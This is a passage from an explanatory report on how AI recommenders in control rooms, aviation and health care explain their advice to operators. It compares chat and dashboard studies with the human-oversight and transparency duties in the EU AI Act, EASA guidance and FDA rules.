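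An explanation that does not reflect how the recommender reached its recommendation can still direct the operator to something useful. If it mentions a fall in coolant flow, for example, the operator can check the flow meter. But such an explanation does not show what the recommender would do under other conditions, so it is a poor guide to when the recommender will be wrong.

### Keeping the benefits of chat and the evidence in view

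Chat has advantages for non-experts. They can ask a question in their own words, without knowing that the answer requires a "counterfactual", and ask follow-up questions without searching through several screens. In the study by Figliè and colleagues, people with low confidence in their data skills were about 12 percentage points more accurate with chat than with the dashboard, although the planned test of whether data skills changed the effect was inconclusive. Users can also learn from a chat what an explanation cannot answer, which improved comprehension in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues.

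Figliè and colleagues propose combining the chat with the dashboard. The chat would answer the user's first question and direct them to the relevant part of the dashboard, where they could examine the data and ask more specific questions. A safety-critical recommender could go further by using the language model to interpret the question and choose a display, and ordinary software to draw the plot and insert the calculated figures, so that a mistake in the model's wording could not change the numbers on the screen.

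If the operator asks why the system recommends cutting the feed, the screen could show "Coolant flow has fallen by a third in ten minutes", the flow trace, and the readings of both thermometers. The trace and readings would come directly from the plant's sensors and appear without a click. If the tools couldn't calculate an answer, the chat would have to indicate that instead of generating a plausible one. Engineers would also need to label which statements describe the plant and which describe the recommender, since a real fall in coolant flow may not be the reason for the recommendation.

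Nguyen and colleagues suggest slowing people down when the classifier's confidence is low, for example by making them match its output to a trend in a plot before they approve a countermeasure. This would not catch high-confidence errors, which their experiment deliberately included. It might be better to slow people down when the recommendation conflicts with an independent reading, such as a second thermometer that shows a normal temperature.

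These experiments did not test such a combined design, which could divide operators' attention between the chat and the plots. A fair trial would give one group the plots alone and another the same plots with chat, include recommendations that are wrong in ways the plots reveal, and measure how long operators take. The easiest data question took managers 81 seconds with chat, two thirds of the time the reactor operator has. Typed conversation is better suited to the pulp-mill operators' search through past records, while an operator facing a shutdown would need buttons for likely questions or the evidence already on the screen.

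## What must operators be told under law and safety rules?

Some laws and safety rules set a minimum for what people must know about an AI recommender before they act on its advice. The employer still largely chooses whether its operators see a chat, a plot or a bare percentage. The European Union's AI Act, European aviation rules and United States law on health software each set this minimum differently.

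The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical recommender, a neural network that displays only a recommended action and a confidence score, such as "disconnect line 4: 80 per cent". Engineers could build the same kind of system for a power grid's control room, an air traffic control centre or a hospital.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its main duties concern "high-risk" systems. The company that develops a system is the provider, and the organisation that uses it, usually the employer, is the deployer. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the legal definition of "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The Act instead describes the person at the console as someone to whom the deployer has assigned human oversight.

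Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires the instructions to include some information in every case and other information only under certain conditions.

| Compulsory | Only where applicable, appropriate or relevant |
|---|---|
| The system's intended purpose | Its ability to provide information that explains its output |
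| Its tested accuracy, and the measures used | Information that helps people interpret the output |
| Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy | Details of the input data and the training data |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Its performance for particular groups of people |
| The human oversight measures | How to collect and interpret its logs |

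The provider must therefore describe the error boundary, as far as it is known, but explanations only where they apply. This priority fits the experiments by Rieger and colleagues, in which people did better when they knew about a specific weakness. However, Article 13 does not define how specific the description must be.

Article 14 concerns the operator more directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

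- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Article 14 is stricter about AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border work. The Act does not require a second person to confirm a recommendation to shut down part of a power grid.

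The deployer must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to a May 2026 copy of the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July amendment left this duty unchanged. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must also tell affected workers that they will be subject to its use, but this duty does not require the employer to tell them anything else.

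The provider therefore gives information about the error boundary to the employer, who gives it to the operator. It may not reach the operator if the instructions stay in the engineering office. Articles 14 and 26 give the employer reason to share it, but neither requires the operator to pass an exam.

A separate duty on AI literacy became weaker in 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to support the development of that knowledge, but are explicitly not required to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

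### Which recommenders the Act covers

Many control-room recommenders may fall outside these rules. For infrastructure, the high-risk category covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A chemical plant's reactor is not on that list, but its recommender could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, that an outside body must assess.

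The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, also clarifies what a safety component is. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Under the law's explanatory part, systems intended solely for user assistance or performance optimisation do not have a safety function. A vendor that sells a recommender to raise output might therefore escape duties that would apply if it sold the same program to prevent accidents, unless the program's failure would endanger people or property.

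Examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which refers to draft guidelines, show that similar systems can be classified differently. A system that detects anomalies in a power grid and supports decisions about shutdowns is high-risk, but one that warns the control centre of a likely outage, so that the operator can switch loads, is not. The Commission reasons that the second system is one precaution among several and that a false warning does not itself cause an outage.

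That argument addresses false alarms better than it addresses problems the system misses. If operators come to depend on the warnings, they may look less carefully for trouble when the system gives no warning. The Commission's reasoning is most reliable where operators would still notice the problem without the system, and the employer would have to check whether they would.

### When the duties begin

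The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. The amending law postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Systems | Start of the high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in an electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
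| Regulated products and their safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for use by public authorities, including those already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest for older systems |

Under the exemption for older systems, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A grid company could therefore install a recommender in 2029 that comes without the information Article 13 requires.

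The amending law moved machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent health and safety requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 contains the Act's explicit right to an explanation, but the right belongs to people affected by a decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, they can ask the deployer what part the AI played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

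Article 86 provides an explanation after a decision, which a loan applicant could use to contest a refusal, but an operator needs information before deciding. The article also excludes critical infrastructure, so a household that loses power after a grid operator follows bad advice cannot claim an explanation under it. It applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but it depends on a high-risk classification whose rules begin only in December 2027, so its effect in the meantime is uncertain.

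### Explanations for pilots and air traffic controllers

European aviation rules come closest to describing what an explanation should do for an operator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability in a way that calls for information that is reliable, has the right level of detail and comes at the right time. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, turns this definition into objectives for applicants seeking approval.

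The applicant first has to identify which outputs need an explanation. The explanation should be clear and unambiguous, and help the pilot or controller judge whether the recommended action is appropriate. Its level of detail should suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise. The applicant also has to decide when to show the explanation, considering how urgent the situation is, and let users ask for more detail when they need it. A further objective is to indicate how reliable the output is, based on actual measurements or a quantified level of uncertainty.

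These objectives allow for differences between users, such as those in the French air traffic study. A designer could meet them by showing little during an emergency and more before or after it.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records that EASA published its first formal proposal on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and the public had three months to comment, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that this second proposal would connect the general specifications to existing aviation regulations. The proposed framework classifies AI systems by how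 much authority they have and adjusts the evidence required according to their effect on safety.

The AI Act affects aviation rules indirectly. When the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. This obligation doesn't cover the deployer's duty to choose competent overseers, which is in a different section of the Act, but aviation already has its own licensing and training rules.

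### Independent review in United States health software

Explanation helps determine which health software counts as a medical device under United States law. Under a 2016 change to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that supports a health professional's decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support or provide recommendations to a professional. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it.

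The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this test in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, intended users and required inputs, and explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation. The professional should also be able to see the relevant information for each patient and whether any of it is missing.

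Under the FDA guidance, software for time-critical decisions does not meet the criterion for independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A program that recommends immediate treatment for a suspected stroke would still count as a medical device, even if it explained its reasons very well. EASA asks designers to adapt the explanation when time is short, whereas the FDA concludes that an explanation cannot support independent review when there is no time to use it.

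Software that fails the test is still legal, but it is subject to device regulation, under which the FDA may require evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale. An opaque system can therefore reach hospitals without an explanation of its recommendations if other evidence supports it.

### The same confidence score under each set of rules

The next table compares what people must receive, and whether anyone has to show that it works.

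| Rules | Who needs the information | What and when | Whether understanding or better decisions must be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The employer and the operator | Accuracy, limits and oversight measures with the system; the ability to oversee it throughout use | The system's accuracy needs testing, but there is no set test of operators |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | No |
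| EASA's objectives | The pilot or controller | Enough to judge whether an action is appropriate, at a time that suits the situation | The applicant has to justify the design, but the objectives set no required improvement in decisions |
| US test of independent review | The health professional | The basis for a recommendation, in time to review it | Not for software that passes; device regulation may require evidence for the rest |

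In the grid control room, assuming the recommender is high-risk, showing a score of 80 per cent without reasons could arguably satisfy the AI Act if the other requirements are met. Articles 13 and 14 do not explicitly require the screen to show reasons for each recommendation. The instructions would have to give the system's tested accuracy and known limits. Operators would need a way to override the system, and they would need to know what 80 per cent means, including whether recommendations with that score are right about 80 per cent of the time.

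In air traffic control, the score could meet EASA's objective on reliability if the developer had based it on measurements, but it would not help a controller understand why turning one aircraft is better than changing another's altitude. If the applicant had identified a need to explain that choice, the score alone would not be enough.

If hospital software showed a doctor only a percentage, the doctor could not review the basis for its recommendation, so the software would fail the test and count as a medical device. It might still keep its simple display after FDA review.

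### What the rules leave open

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes ways to test this, ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that the grid recommender has a stop button, a manual and a warning about over-reliance. An experiment would give operators wrong recommendations in a simulator and count how many they reject.

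The two tests could easily give opposite results. In the flight-simulator study, a checklist would have recorded only that the pilots had received a warning, not that many of them then overlooked the traffic at Hanover. But few control rooms could run such an experiment on their own, so a regulator that required one everywhere might make some useful systems too expensive to approve.

Automation bias is especially hard to regulate by requiring that operators be told about it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, and that responsibility for reducing it falls unevenly on providers and deployers. An operator can know about the bias and still accept bad advice at the end of a night shift. The provider designs the screen, but the employer mostly controls staffing and time pressure.

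None of these rules establishes that explanations improve decisions, and experiments on the question have had mixed results. Regulators still have a reason to require information, because a system that has passed its tests will sometimes be wrong, and an operator who does not know its limits has little basis for refusing its advice. The 2026 amending law lists a lack of transparency among the risks specific to AI, alongside bias, poor accuracy and unpredictable behaviour. Article 14 treats human oversight as protection against the risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements.

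EASA likewise stated in a 2026 paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a workable role with training, alerts and the means to override and recover. It expects users, organisations and authorities to be told a system's intended function, limitations and assumptions. The US test has a similar purpose, since a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation can make the decision themselves. In each case, the information lets people reject bad advice and makes it fairer to hold them accountable, even if it does not make them more likely to be right.
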